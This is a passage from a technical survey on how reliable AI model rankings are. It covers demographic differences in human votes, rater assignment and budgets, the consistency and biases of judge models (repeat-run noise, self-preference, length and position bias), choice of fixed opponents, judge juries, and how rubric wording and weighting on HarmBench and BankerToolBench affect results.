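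A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, came first with Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. These differences are real but limited, since the average shift would be about nine places if the groups' rankings were unrelated to the overall ranking.

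Some of the movement must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. Chance doesn't easily explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics, since the groups were of similar size. A bigger problem is that participants chose their own topics, so older and younger people may have asked for different things, and the models may have been better at some than others.

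The overall leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 95.6 per cent posterior probability of being best. This is the probability, given the data and the assumptions of the fit, that its census-weighted strength is the highest of the 28. It can be that high even though young Americans put another model first, because it describes an average over groups. (How to combine groups that disagree is a later topic.)

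One of those assumptions is that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up. The team checked this using tie rates and found that particular combinations of two characteristics accounted for between 7 and 50 per cent of the variation. The additive fit may therefore miss effects specific to, say, one ethnic group within one party.

Participants could pick an overall winner far more easily than they could compare the models' safety. They declared ties in only 10 per cent of overall judgments, but in 65 per cent of judgments on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to behave unsafely. If so, recruiting a more representative public wouldn't be enough to rank models on safety, because the participants would also need conversations in which safety comes up.

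Language seems to produce even larger shifts, but they are harder to interpret. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, split about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models by language. The top five models moved 5 to 14 places on average when only votes in one language family were counted, and Grok-4 fell to last place among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. A model that writes poor Arabic will lose votes on Arabic prompts whoever casts them, so the shifts could reflect the models' abilities as much as the voters' preferences. Some groups were also small, and the cut-off in one analysis was 50 votes, fewer than the number of models.

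### Carelessness, severity and taste

Annotators may disagree because some of them aren't paying attention or because they want different things. If inattentive annotators cast a share r of the votes at random, the expected gap in win rate between two models that face the same opponents shrinks to 1 − r times its size, but their expected order stays the same. A group with different preferences raises some models and lowers others, and more votes from the same group won't undo that.

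Careless votes can still change the order of closely ranked models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, replaced 10 per cent of 55,000 Arena votes with random ones and tracked the ranks of three of the 64 models. One stayed in 21st place, one rose from 39th to 34th, and one fell from 36th to 41st. The three together appeared in less than a tenth of the data, so their ranks were probably already uncertain.

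Filtering out voters who disagree with the majority is a poor way to remove careless ones, because it would also remove many who were doing their best. Zhao and colleagues asked four keen computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, with clear guidelines and no time limit. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 depending on the criterion and the pair of models. The general readers in the creative writing study by Chakrabarty and colleagues agreed at only 0.08 on quality, but as a group they clearly preferred the AI.

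A better approach is to compare whole rankings, because people who disagree about single items often agree about which models are better overall, but this requires many votes from each person. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) made a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. The average correlation between these rankings and the overall one was 0.43 using Elo ratings and 0.04 using Bradley–Terry scores. The paper concludes that individual preferences differ dramatically from the average.

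So few votes make it hard to conclude that people differ in taste. With 25 votes and 20 models, each model appears only two or three times. A model that wins all its comparisons has no finite best Bradley–Terry score, which makes the fit very unstable on so little data. The same votes also gave two quite different correlations, so the method clearly affects the result. A useful baseline would be simulated voters who all share one ranking and cast equally few votes. Only a correlation well below theirs would suggest differences in taste.

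People can also become harsher without changing which model they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of voters answering "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, that share went from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

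This is the same kind of severity described for the three judges in the first section, and it did not change the models' order. It would distort the ranking on a leaderboard that scored each model by its share of acceptable answers and tested the models at different times, because models tested later would face harsher voters.

### Who rates which output

An annotator's severity cancels out only if that annotator rates every model equally often. Suppose model A deserves 80 points and model B 78, and one of two raters takes eight points off everything. If the harsh rater gets three-quarters of A's outputs and one-quarter of B's, A averages 74 and B averages 76, so B ranks first even though neither rater preferred it.

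Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, measured how much the assignment of raters matters. They collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations, with three professional translators rating every system's version of each document. They simulated many smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings and checked how often two studies with the same design agreed.

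Their measure of agreement is the stable ranking probability. Take two studies, and list every pair of systems for which the first study found a statistically significant difference. The second study agrees if it puts all those pairs in the same order, whether or not its own differences are significant. Then

stable ranking probability = ordered pairs of studies that agree / all ordered pairs of studies

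If the first study finds A significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D, a second study that puts A above B but D above C counts as a complete failure. Riley and colleagues wanted a strict measure because average tau depends mostly on pairs of systems that any study can tell apart. A study that finds no significant differences counts as agreeing with any other study, so a high value means little if the studies are too small to find any. Repeated studies can also agree on the wrong order.

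The best design gave one rater all the systems' outputs for the same document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability over unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equally many outputs from every system, but from different documents, also helped, though generally less. This second design cancels out a rater's overall severity but not their reaction to a particular document, such as strict views on how legal prose should sound.

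Analysts can partly correct the scores afterwards by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This helped most when the assignment had been uneven.

### More items or more raters?

With a fixed budget, a benchmark builder can collect one rating per item on many items or several ratings per item on fewer items. Riley and colleagues found that one rating per document consistently gave more stable rankings than two ratings per document on half as many documents.

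A rough formula shows why. Suppose N items get K ratings each from a total of R different people. The variance of the measured gap between two models is then about

I/N + E/(NK) + T/R

where I is how much the gap varies between items, E is the random noise in a single rating, and T is how much the gap varies between people because of their tastes. The budget fixes NK, so the middle term stays the same however the ratings are spread. More items reduce the first term. Only more people reduce the last one, and it doesn't matter whether they rate the same items or different ones.

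The translators in this study came from pools of six and seven experts who knew the task well. The result is therefore a good guide to using a few experts, but not to how many people are needed to represent a wider public.

Extra ratings per item help more when the label is an average of opinions, such as how offensive people find a comment. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated two models and compared their outputs with such averages. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 ratings per item to detect a difference in the models' average error. When the comparison only counted which model came closer on each item, extra items helped more than extra ratings, because a small change in the average seldom changes which model is closer.

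These simulations treated each rating as if it came from a new person. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) instead resampled raters together with all their ratings, so that someone with unusual views kept those views on every item. In one of its datasets, DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations for safety. The team tested whether they could tell a simulated model that answered like the raters from one with 30 per cent of its answers changed at random.

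Tracking individuals made the models harder to tell apart. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value (the chance of seeing a difference this large if the models were equally good) rose from 0.019 to 0.045. For average error, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, the largest number tested. On a dataset of toxic comments, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20, and the number of ratings needed doubled from 500 to 1,000.

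These numbers aren't enough to design a benchmark, because a budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 raters per conversation covers only ten conversations, which could hardly represent everything people discuss with a chatbot. Whether more raters per item are needed also depends on the measure. For accuracy on the toxic comments, tracking individuals raised the budget from 500 ratings to 2,500, but one rating per comment was still best.

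Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores, while Pandita and colleagues tested how closely models matched the raters' own answers, so their results are compatible. For an ordinary preference leaderboard, the formula favours collecting one vote on each of many prompts, from as many different people as possible.

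## How much does a ranking change when the judge model changes?

Collecting that many votes takes time. In July 2026 Arena added automatic "AutoEval" ratings to its leaderboards to cover the period before enough people have voted on a new model. Other benchmarks use a judge model instead of human votes. This is cheap, and Han and Kim paid about $157 for 60,000 verdicts. But a different judge might give a different ranking, and even the same judge might do so on a second run.

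### The same judge, run again

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Krishna Ayyagari of Google collected answers from ten models and had four judges mark the same answers ten times each. Ayyagari set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so each judge should have given the same verdicts every time. But two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge, disagreed on an average of 4.9 per cent of comparisons on Arena-Hard and 5.3 per cent on AlpacaEval, a similar benchmark.

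On Arena-Hard, only 12.5 per cent of comparisons got different verdicts in different runs. In those cases, two runs gave different verdicts about 40 per cent of the time. Many of them were probably close calls.

The Gemini judge's top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs. A rough calculation shows why. If every changed verdict goes from a win to a loss or back, a flip rate of f over n prompts gives a model's win rate a standard deviation between runs of

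√(f / 2n)

With f = 0.049 and n = 500, repeat-run noise is 0.7 percentage points. The choice of prompts adds about 2.2 points for a model that wins half its comparisons. Repeat-run noise therefore mostly reorders models that are nearly tied. For example, two Llama models with AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 per cent traded places in four of the ten runs.

Some judges are much more consistent between runs than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13 per cent of its Arena-Hard verdicts, although part of this consistency may be an artefact, because Ayyagari did not stop the provider from returning stored results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2 per cent, and its top three differed between runs more than half the time. But every judge kept the same model in first place in all its runs, and two Arena-Hard rankings from the same judge had an average tau between 0.90 and 0.98.

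### A different judge on the same answers

Changing the judge had a larger effect on Arena-Hard. The highest tau between two judges' rankings was 0.87, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The lowest was the 0.42 mentioned earlier, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. That value is very uncertain because the rankings cover only ten models. Its p-value is 0.11, so the two rankings might be unrelated. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the kind of upgrade a benchmark might make routinely, gave a tau of 0.78, or about five reversed pairs out of 45. On AlpacaEval the judges agreed much better, with taus from 0.87 to 0.96.

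Cut-off answers in the Arena-Hard data might explain part of this contrast. Ayyagari capped answers at 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), which truncated about 13 per cent of the answers on Arena-Hard and hardly any on AlpacaEval. If some judges penalise unfinished answers more than others do, they will disagree about long-winded models for a reason that has little to do with the models' quality.

Ayyagari also listed 15 expected orderings, such as Claude Opus 4.5 above the older Opus 4.1. Most came from companies' own product tiers, successive model generations or public leaderboards. Twelve held in all ten runs of the Gemini judge, but only eight held in every run of every judge. In three of the seven failures, the judges picked different winners. In two, the judges agreed on the winner overall, but one judge's result flipped in some runs. In the last two, every judge preferred the model expected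 to lose, so the fault lies with the expected ordering rather than the judges.

Requiring every run of every judge to agree is strict. If each judge only has to give the expected result in most of its runs, 10 of the 15 comparisons hold. The list is also short and hand-picked, so it is not a good guide to how many published comparisons would hold.

### Can a judge be wrong about answers and right about models?

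How well a judge model assesses single answers can differ from how well it ranks models. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) found this in *JuStRank*, where they compared the rankings produced by 48 judges with a human-based leaderboard. They argued that the usual test, checking a judge's verdicts on single answers, misses what matters for a leaderboard. As with a faulty answer key, the effect on the ranking depends on whether the judge's errors favour certain models.

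Han and Kim set out to confirm this view. Before collecting the verdicts, they registered a prediction that the typical judge would often disagree with individual votes but would still produce a ranking close to the voters', with a median tau above 0.8. (They had planned to use six judges and dropped one after seeing some of the results, for what they describe as logistical reasons.)

| Judge | Agreement with single votes (Cohen's kappa) | Tau with the voters' ranking |
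|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Majority of the five | 0.27 | 0.78 |

Cohen's kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so every judge agreed poorly with single votes. But the median tau was only 0.67, so the second half of the prediction failed. Of the five judges, only Flash-Lite and Haiku are good examples of what Gera and colleagues described. Agreement on single votes was still informative, because the judges with the highest kappa also had the highest tau, but five judges are too few to show a general pattern.

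The two larger Claude models agreed with the voters less than the two cheap models at the top did. Larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but Han and Kim did not test this. Luna may have done poorly because it ran with reasoning turned off.

Collecting more verdicts from a judge that disagrees with the voters doesn't remove the disagreement. Han and Kim looked at 23 pairs of models in which one model won at least 60 per cent of the votes. Haiku needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the voters' preference reliably in 22 of the pairs. Opus failed to do so in eight pairs and Luna failed in 16, at any sample size up to 100.

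### Does a second judge confirm the first?

People without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another company, because the result seems safer if both judges prefer the same model. Han and Kim tested this with their three cheap judges, each from a different company, on the 23 model pairs where the voters had a statistically significant preference. A judge, or two judges together, counted as reaching a conclusion if their verdicts also showed a significant preference.

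| Source of the conclusion | Pairs with a conclusion | Conclusions that matched the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

On average, 80 per cent of single-judge conclusions matched the voters, compared with 90 per cent of conclusions that two judges shared. All of the improvement came from removing Luna's errors. Half of Luna's conclusions were wrong, and requiring a second judge to agree removed most of those, but it also left 15 of the 23 pairs without any conclusion. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite brought no improvement, because both were wrong about the same pair.

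Someone without human labels can't distinguish Haiku's agreement with Flash-Lite from its agreement with Luna. Disagreement between two judges shows that at least one of them predicts the voters' preferences poorly, but judges that agree may be making the same mistake.

A small set of human labels would identify the poor judge directly, provided the labels come from the task being judged. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on several benchmarks and found that a judge's rank often changed from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they reflect objective correctness.

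### Biased judges or noisy voters?

When all three cheap judges picked a winner, they all disagreed with the voter 15.8 per cent of the time. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened only 3.5 per cent of the time. The difference could come from a bias the judges share or from unusual votes, since Han and Kim had only one vote per comparison.

Suppose that one response really is better, that each voter picks the worse one with probability v, and that each judge does so independently with probability e. All three judges disagree with the voter if the voter is wrong and they are all right, or the reverse:

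v(1 − e)³ + (1 − v)e³

If voters are wrong a quarter of the time (v = 0.25) and judges 15 per cent of the time (e = 0.15), all three judges disagree with the voter on 15.6 per cent of comparisons. Each judge disagrees with the voter 32.5 per cent of the time, so if these disagreements were independent, all three would disagree with the voter only 0.325³, or 3.4 per cent, of the time. The judges in this example share no bias, yet the figures almost exactly match the real ones. Flawless voters and judges with shared mistakes could also produce the same figures. Collecting several votes on each comparison would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

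Han and Kim found a hint that voter noise explains a good deal. This noise averages out over the roughly 100 votes on each pair of models, and at the level of pairs the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

Arena's own team ran a similar comparison with twelve judges in a September 2026 post called *Self-preference of AI judges*. Han and Kim report that the judges assessed 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 and agreed with each other far more often than with the voters. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter agreed only 60.6 per cent of the time. That is low, but the same ambiguity applies. The team also looked only at single verdicts, and the judges and voters could still rank the models in the same order if the voters' disagreements were random.

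### Why some judges favour some models

A judge may score its own answers higher simply because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates bias from differences in quality by using human experts' ratings as an independent measure of quality. It tests whether a judge scores its own answers higher, relative to other models' answers, than those ratings would predict. In a test of nine judges on more than 5,000 prompts with answers, some judges, including GPT-4o, did.

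Judges vary a lot in how much they favour their own company's models. In Han and Kim's comparison with the voters, described earlier, the difference between how much each judge favoured its own company's models and how much it favoured other companies' models was +0.19 for Flash-Lite, +0.17 for Opus, +0.13 for Sonnet, −0.04 for Luna and −0.14 for Haiku. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) used models trained to have different characters to judge stories, and found that they only slightly preferred stories from the same character or model family.

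Where a judge prefers its own developer's models, that preference can easily reorder close models. The Opus judge scored Anthropic's models 0.10 higher than the voters did, so a Claude model that won 45 per cent of the votes would win about 55 per cent of that judge's verdicts. In Ayyagari's data, only the Gemini judge ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges ranked them in the opposite order, although the unfinished answers might also explain this.

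One remedy is to stop judges from judging their own company's models, but this would have removed 31 to 63 per cent of the comparisons in Han and Kim's sample, depending on the judge. It also wouldn't have affected the largest preference they found, which was Luna's for Anthropic's models.

A judge biased towards long answers or lists will also favour the models that write them. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation on MT-Bench between the verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers (about 0.01 at most, and 0.003 for GPT-4o). But a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, covered in EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (November 2026), found that changing an answer's length reversed GPT-4o's verdict 36.6 per cent of the time, and rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed it 39.4 per cent of the time.

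These results can both be right. If the longer answers in a benchmark are also worse in other ways, a judge's bias toward length may not produce a correlation between length and score. Rewriting an answer to change its length tests for the bias more directly, though it may also change the answer's quality.

Answer length seems to partly explain one of Ayyagari's surprising results. On AlpacaEval, every judge ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43 per cent shorter. When Ayyagari kept only answers close in length to the fixed opponent's, two of the three judges preferred Opus. The other surprising result, that a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one, remained after the same check.

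The order of the answers also affects some judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of MT-Bench answers in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would pick the first answer as often as the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of an even split. Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away, picking the answer in one position 69 per cent of the time. Rerunning Qwen would not have revealed this bias, because its verdicts were consistent across runs, with a reliability above 0.95.

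The order in which answers are shown matters most when they are similar. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers that the same model had written to each question. When the order was swapped, even the best judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did not keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of these cases. Some of this inconsistency would also appear if the judges repeated the comparisons in the same order.

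A position bias does not always change a ranking. If every pair appears in both orders, the bias cancels out and only shrinks the gaps between models. If the fixed opponent always comes first, as it did in Ayyagari's main experiment, the bias raises or lowers every candidate's score, much like judge severity. It distorts the ranking when some models appear in the favoured position more often than others.

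### The fixed opponent

Comparing every pair among 22 models takes 231 comparisons per prompt. Comparing them all with one fixed opponent, or anchor, takes only 21, which is why Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval do it. To measure how this shortcut affects rankings, *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya et al.) used each of 22 models in turn as the anchor on 750 Arena-Hard prompts and compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from all 231 pairs, using five different judges.

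The best opponents came from the middle of the ranking and the worst from the two ends. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the worst opponent was o3, the strongest of the 22 models. Using o3 gave a ranking whose tau with the all-pairs ranking was 0.14 lower than with the best opponent.

Most comparisons against a very strong opponent don't help rank the other models. If ten of the other 21 models beat the opponent on a prompt and eleven lose, the results separate 10 × 11 = 110 of the 210 pairs of those models. If all 21 lose, the results separate no pairs, at least when the judge records only wins and losses. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model.

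Small differences between two models are hard to detect because a prompt doesn't help separate them when both get the same verdict against the opponent. A standard one-sided test needs 617 prompts with different verdicts to show that one model beats another 55 per cent of the time. With o3 as the opponent, the verdicts differed on only 45 per cent of prompts, so the benchmark would need about 1,372 prompts. With o3 Mini, the most informative opponent, they differed on 61 per cent, so the benchmark would need 1,012, still more than the 750 it has.

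Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of opponent matters about as much as the choice of judge. When they compared every pair of models, tau with Arena's human ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of the five judges. Between the best and worst of the 22 opponents, it differed by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. But the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of options. For values drawn from a normal distribution, the gap is about 1.6 times as large among 22 options as among five, so the opponent probably matters no more than the judge, and perhaps somewhat less.

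### Juries of judges

Averaging several judges should dilute each one's peculiarities. How well this works depends on whether they share them. If the judges' errors have the same variance and any two have a correlation of ρ, a jury of J judges is worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Han and Kim cite a 2026 paper by Guneet Kohli, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, which found strongly correlated errors on a language-understanding task. By this formula, a correlation of about 0.44 would reduce nine judges to two. Adding more would barely help, because even an infinite jury would be worth only 1/ρ, or 2.3 judges.

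Han and Kim's jury, a majority vote of their five judges, had a tau of 0.78 with the voters' ranking. Haiku and Flash-Lite each did better alone, but the jury beat the other three judges, and the average tau of a single judge was 0.66. Someone who doesn't know which judge is best would probably do better with the jury than with a judge picked at random. All five judges rated the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than the voters did, so taking a majority vote could not correct this.

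Juries look better in some other studies. Feng and colleagues found that panels improved on the consistency of single judges by up to 15 per cent, but a consistent panel can still be biased. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used human experts' scores to train a system that predicts which of ten judges will be reliable on a given text, picks the most promising ones and weights their scores by predicted reliability. This jury tracked the experts' scores of summaries and search-based answers better than any single judge or fixed jury did. In two tasks where they varied its size, the benefit peaked at about five to eight judges and then declined slightly. However, the system needs human labels for training, and Li and colleagues measured agreement on individual texts, not on the order of models.

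*Decentralized Arena* (2026) has the largest jury, with 66 models judging each other, and its results reach a correlation of up to 97 per cent with human judgments. But 66 models probably include many pairs that almost any judge could order correctly. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Progress Illusion* that developers usually need to compare models of similar ability, and argue for testing judges on such pairs instead.

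## How much do the wording and weighting of the rubric matter?

A benchmark's developers can keep the same judge but change its rubric. They can reword, reweight, or replace the criteria. They can also change the form of the answer, for example by accepting several ratings for an item instead of requiring only one.

### Rewording the same criteria

HarmBench is a set of 400 requests for harmful content, in categories from cybercrime to copyright. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response to each request from each of six models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the six, judge them with 12 prompts. All 12 defined a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the harmful act. In half of the prompts, Zhang instructed the judge to split the response into claims and check each one, and in the other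 half to make a single overall assessment. Half of each group also gave the judge the role of a safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

The wording of the judge's instructions changed the scores a lot. The judge rated 17.8 per cent of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful when told to "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses to assess potential harmfulness", and 35.1 per cent of the same responses harmful when told to "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level". Across all 12 prompts, the rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent. DeepSeek V3 would meet a requirement of less than 20 per cent with only three of the prompts.

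The ranking changed much less. Kendall's tau between the rankings from two prompts averaged 0.89, which means that two prompts ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently, on average. Each model's lowest and highest rates show how both results can be true.

| Model | Lowest harmful rate (%) | Highest harmful rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
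| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Stricter wording mostly makes the judge more severe, but it doesn't raise every model's rate equally. It leads the judge to count borderline responses as harmful, and here the models with the most clearly harmful responses also seem to have had the most borderline ones. If GPT-4.1 had given few clearly harmful responses but many borderline ones, stricter wording could have moved it down the ranking.

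The reversals were among models with similar rates. Zhang resampled the 400 requests 1,000 times and counted how often at least two of the 12 prompts put a pair of models in opposite orders. This happened in 83.6 per cent of the resamples for GLM-5 and Sonnet 4.6, and in 67.9 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet 4.6. DeepSeek V3 almost never changed places with any other model.

The 83.6 per cent figure makes the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet look less stable than it is, because it counts a disagreement even when only one of the 12 prompts gives a different result. In the original sample, GLM-5 had the higher harmful rate under nine prompts and the lower rate under two, and the models tied under one. So 18 of the 66 pairs of prompts, or 27 per cent, put them in opposite orders. This is a better estimate of how likely a benchmark would be to reverse their order by replacing one of these prompts with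 another. Under three of the prompts, the models' harmful rates differed by less than one response in 400.

Zhang found that small differences in wording changed the rates more than the choice between claim-by-claim and overall assessment did. But that choice seems to matter more than wording for the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet. GLM-5's published rates are higher than Sonnet's under all six claim-by-claim prompts, by 3.8 points on average, while the average difference is about zero under the six overall prompts.

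It isn't clear which words made the judge stricter. The third version was the strictest in nearly every case, but the system prompts (the general instructions that come before each item) of the four third versions share little wording. Differences in the rest of the prompt, which Zhang only outlines, might also have contributed. Without human labels, the experiment can't show which prompt gives the most accurate rates.

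Most of the variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points, so someone interested only in cybercrime or weapons would have much less reason to worry about the wording. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about many of the copyright responses, such as paraphrases of protected text.

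In a second experiment, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judge models. The largest swing hardly changed, at 25.0 points, but the average tau fell to 0.74, or about two reversed pairs in 15. Each judge had its own prompts, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the wording, but it suggests that changing the judge affects the ranking more.

### Changing the weights

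Copyright accounts for a quarter of the HarmBench score simply because 100 of the 400 requests are about copyright. Other benchmarks set their weights explicitly. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, tested nine models on 100 tasks that investment banks give to junior staff, such as building a spreadsheet model of a merger. Experienced bankers wrote a separate rubric for each task, with an average of 150 pass-or-fail criteria. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and a judge model that can open the files checks them one by one. The score for a task is

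100 × (total weight of the criteria passed) / (total weight of all criteria)

Small disagreements about individual weights should hardly affect the ranking. Suppose two models get different verdicts on 50 of 150 equally weighted criteria, and someone randomly raises or lowers each weight by half. The gap between the models on that task then typically changes by about 0.5 × √50 / 150, or 2.4 points. These changes are as likely to help one model as the other, so over 100 tasks the average gap changes by about 0.24 points. The closest neighbours in the ranking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored 53.6 and 53.2, so even they would seldom swap places.

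A change that always moves weight towards the same kind of criterion doesn't average out in this way. The bankers sorted the criteria into six categories, and the leader depends on the category. GPT-5.4, first overall, also leads on following instructions, internal consistency and transparency. Claude Opus 4.6 leads on presentation and on disclosing risks. The overall gap between two models is a weighted average of their gaps in each category:

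overall gap = w₁ × gap₁ + w₂ × gap₂ + …

where the weights w add up to 1. The leader changes only when enough weight moves to the categories where another model is ahead.

The same arithmetic applies to the mix of tasks, for which Lau and colleagues publish exact scores. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 60.3 to 58.8 on client and marketing materials but trails by 49.0 to 57.5 on financial modelling. The two rankings put eight of the 36 pairs of models in opposite orders, which gives a tau of 0.56. But in a benchmark made up of only these two kinds of work, marketing would need more than 85 per cent of the weight for Opus 4.6 to overtake GPT-5.4. The rankings for two kinds of work can therefore differ a lot even though most weightings of the two produce the same winner.

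The weights partly reflect the priorities of the senior bankers, who wanted technical correctness to count most and presentation much less. In a blind comparison of work by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, bankers' preferences on accuracy matched the rubric scores in 83 per cent of the cases where they had a preference. On formatting, the match was 52 per cent, about what chance would give. The comparison covered only 30 pairs of outputs, but it suggests that a bank that cared mainly about appearance would have little reason to rely on the published ranking.

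Weighting can also be so strict that it leaves almost no ranking. Lau and colleagues counted how often a model passed every critical criterion in a task. GPT-5.4 did so on 2 per cent of tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro on none, and the other seven models on 1 per cent each. Those seven are tied under this rule, although their weighted scores ranged from 31 to 56.

Arena's style correction is another kind of reweighting. It adds a term for style, γd, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

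P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ + γd)))

where d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as their length, and γ is how much that difference sways voters. Arena then ranks the models by θ alone, which takes the weight off style. When LMSYS introduced the correction in 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The correction has a drawback: a longer answer may also be more complete, and the fit can then treat part of a real advantage as style.

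### Replacing the criteria

Changing a rubric's criteria may change what it measures. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the ranking of 14 rerankers, programs that put a search engine's results in order. It compared fifteen variants with a rubric of five yes-or-no criteria of increasing difficulty. The easiest is whether a document is on the topic of the query, and the hardest is whether it covers the topic in depth. Pairs of rerankers with a statistically significant difference kept their order under every variant except those that ignored the query or put all the criteria at one end of the difficulty scale.

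A rubric that ignores the query no longer measures relevance. Criteria that are all very hard still measure relevance, but they barely distinguish between most documents. In the model that Schmidt and colleagues use, a document with relevance θ meets a criterion with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

where β is the criterion's difficulty and γ is how sharply it separates documents. With their fitted values, a document at θ = −2 passes the easiest criterion 66 per cent of the time and one at θ = 0 passes it 95 per cent of the time. On the hardest criterion, the same documents pass 1 and 6 per cent of the time. A rubric made up only of criteria like the hardest one would fail both documents nearly every time.

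This test favours stability because the rubric has a limited role in the method. A separate set of comparisons decides the order of the documents for each query. The rubric then stretches and shifts their scores to make queries comparable, which cannot change the order within a query. It affects only how much each misplaced document lowers a reranker's score. The test also provides no evidence about pairs of rerankers that were already too close to separate.

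Where the criteria directly determine the score, replacing them can matter more. Keeping only the presentation criteria in BankerToolBench would put Opus 4.6 first. In HUMAINE, asking people about safety instead of overall quality mostly produced ties. (Replacing the whole scorer of a safety benchmark is a later topic.)

### Judges that don't follow their rubric

Changing a rubric affects a ranking only if the judge uses it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this with four judge models on Arena-Hard Auto. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The team tried to predict the overall verdict from the five scores:

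overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + … + β₅ × style + error

They also tried a more flexible formula that let the criteria interact. If a judge combined its scores according to either formula, the error would be zero.

| Judge | Share of variation in the overall verdict that the five scores did not explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
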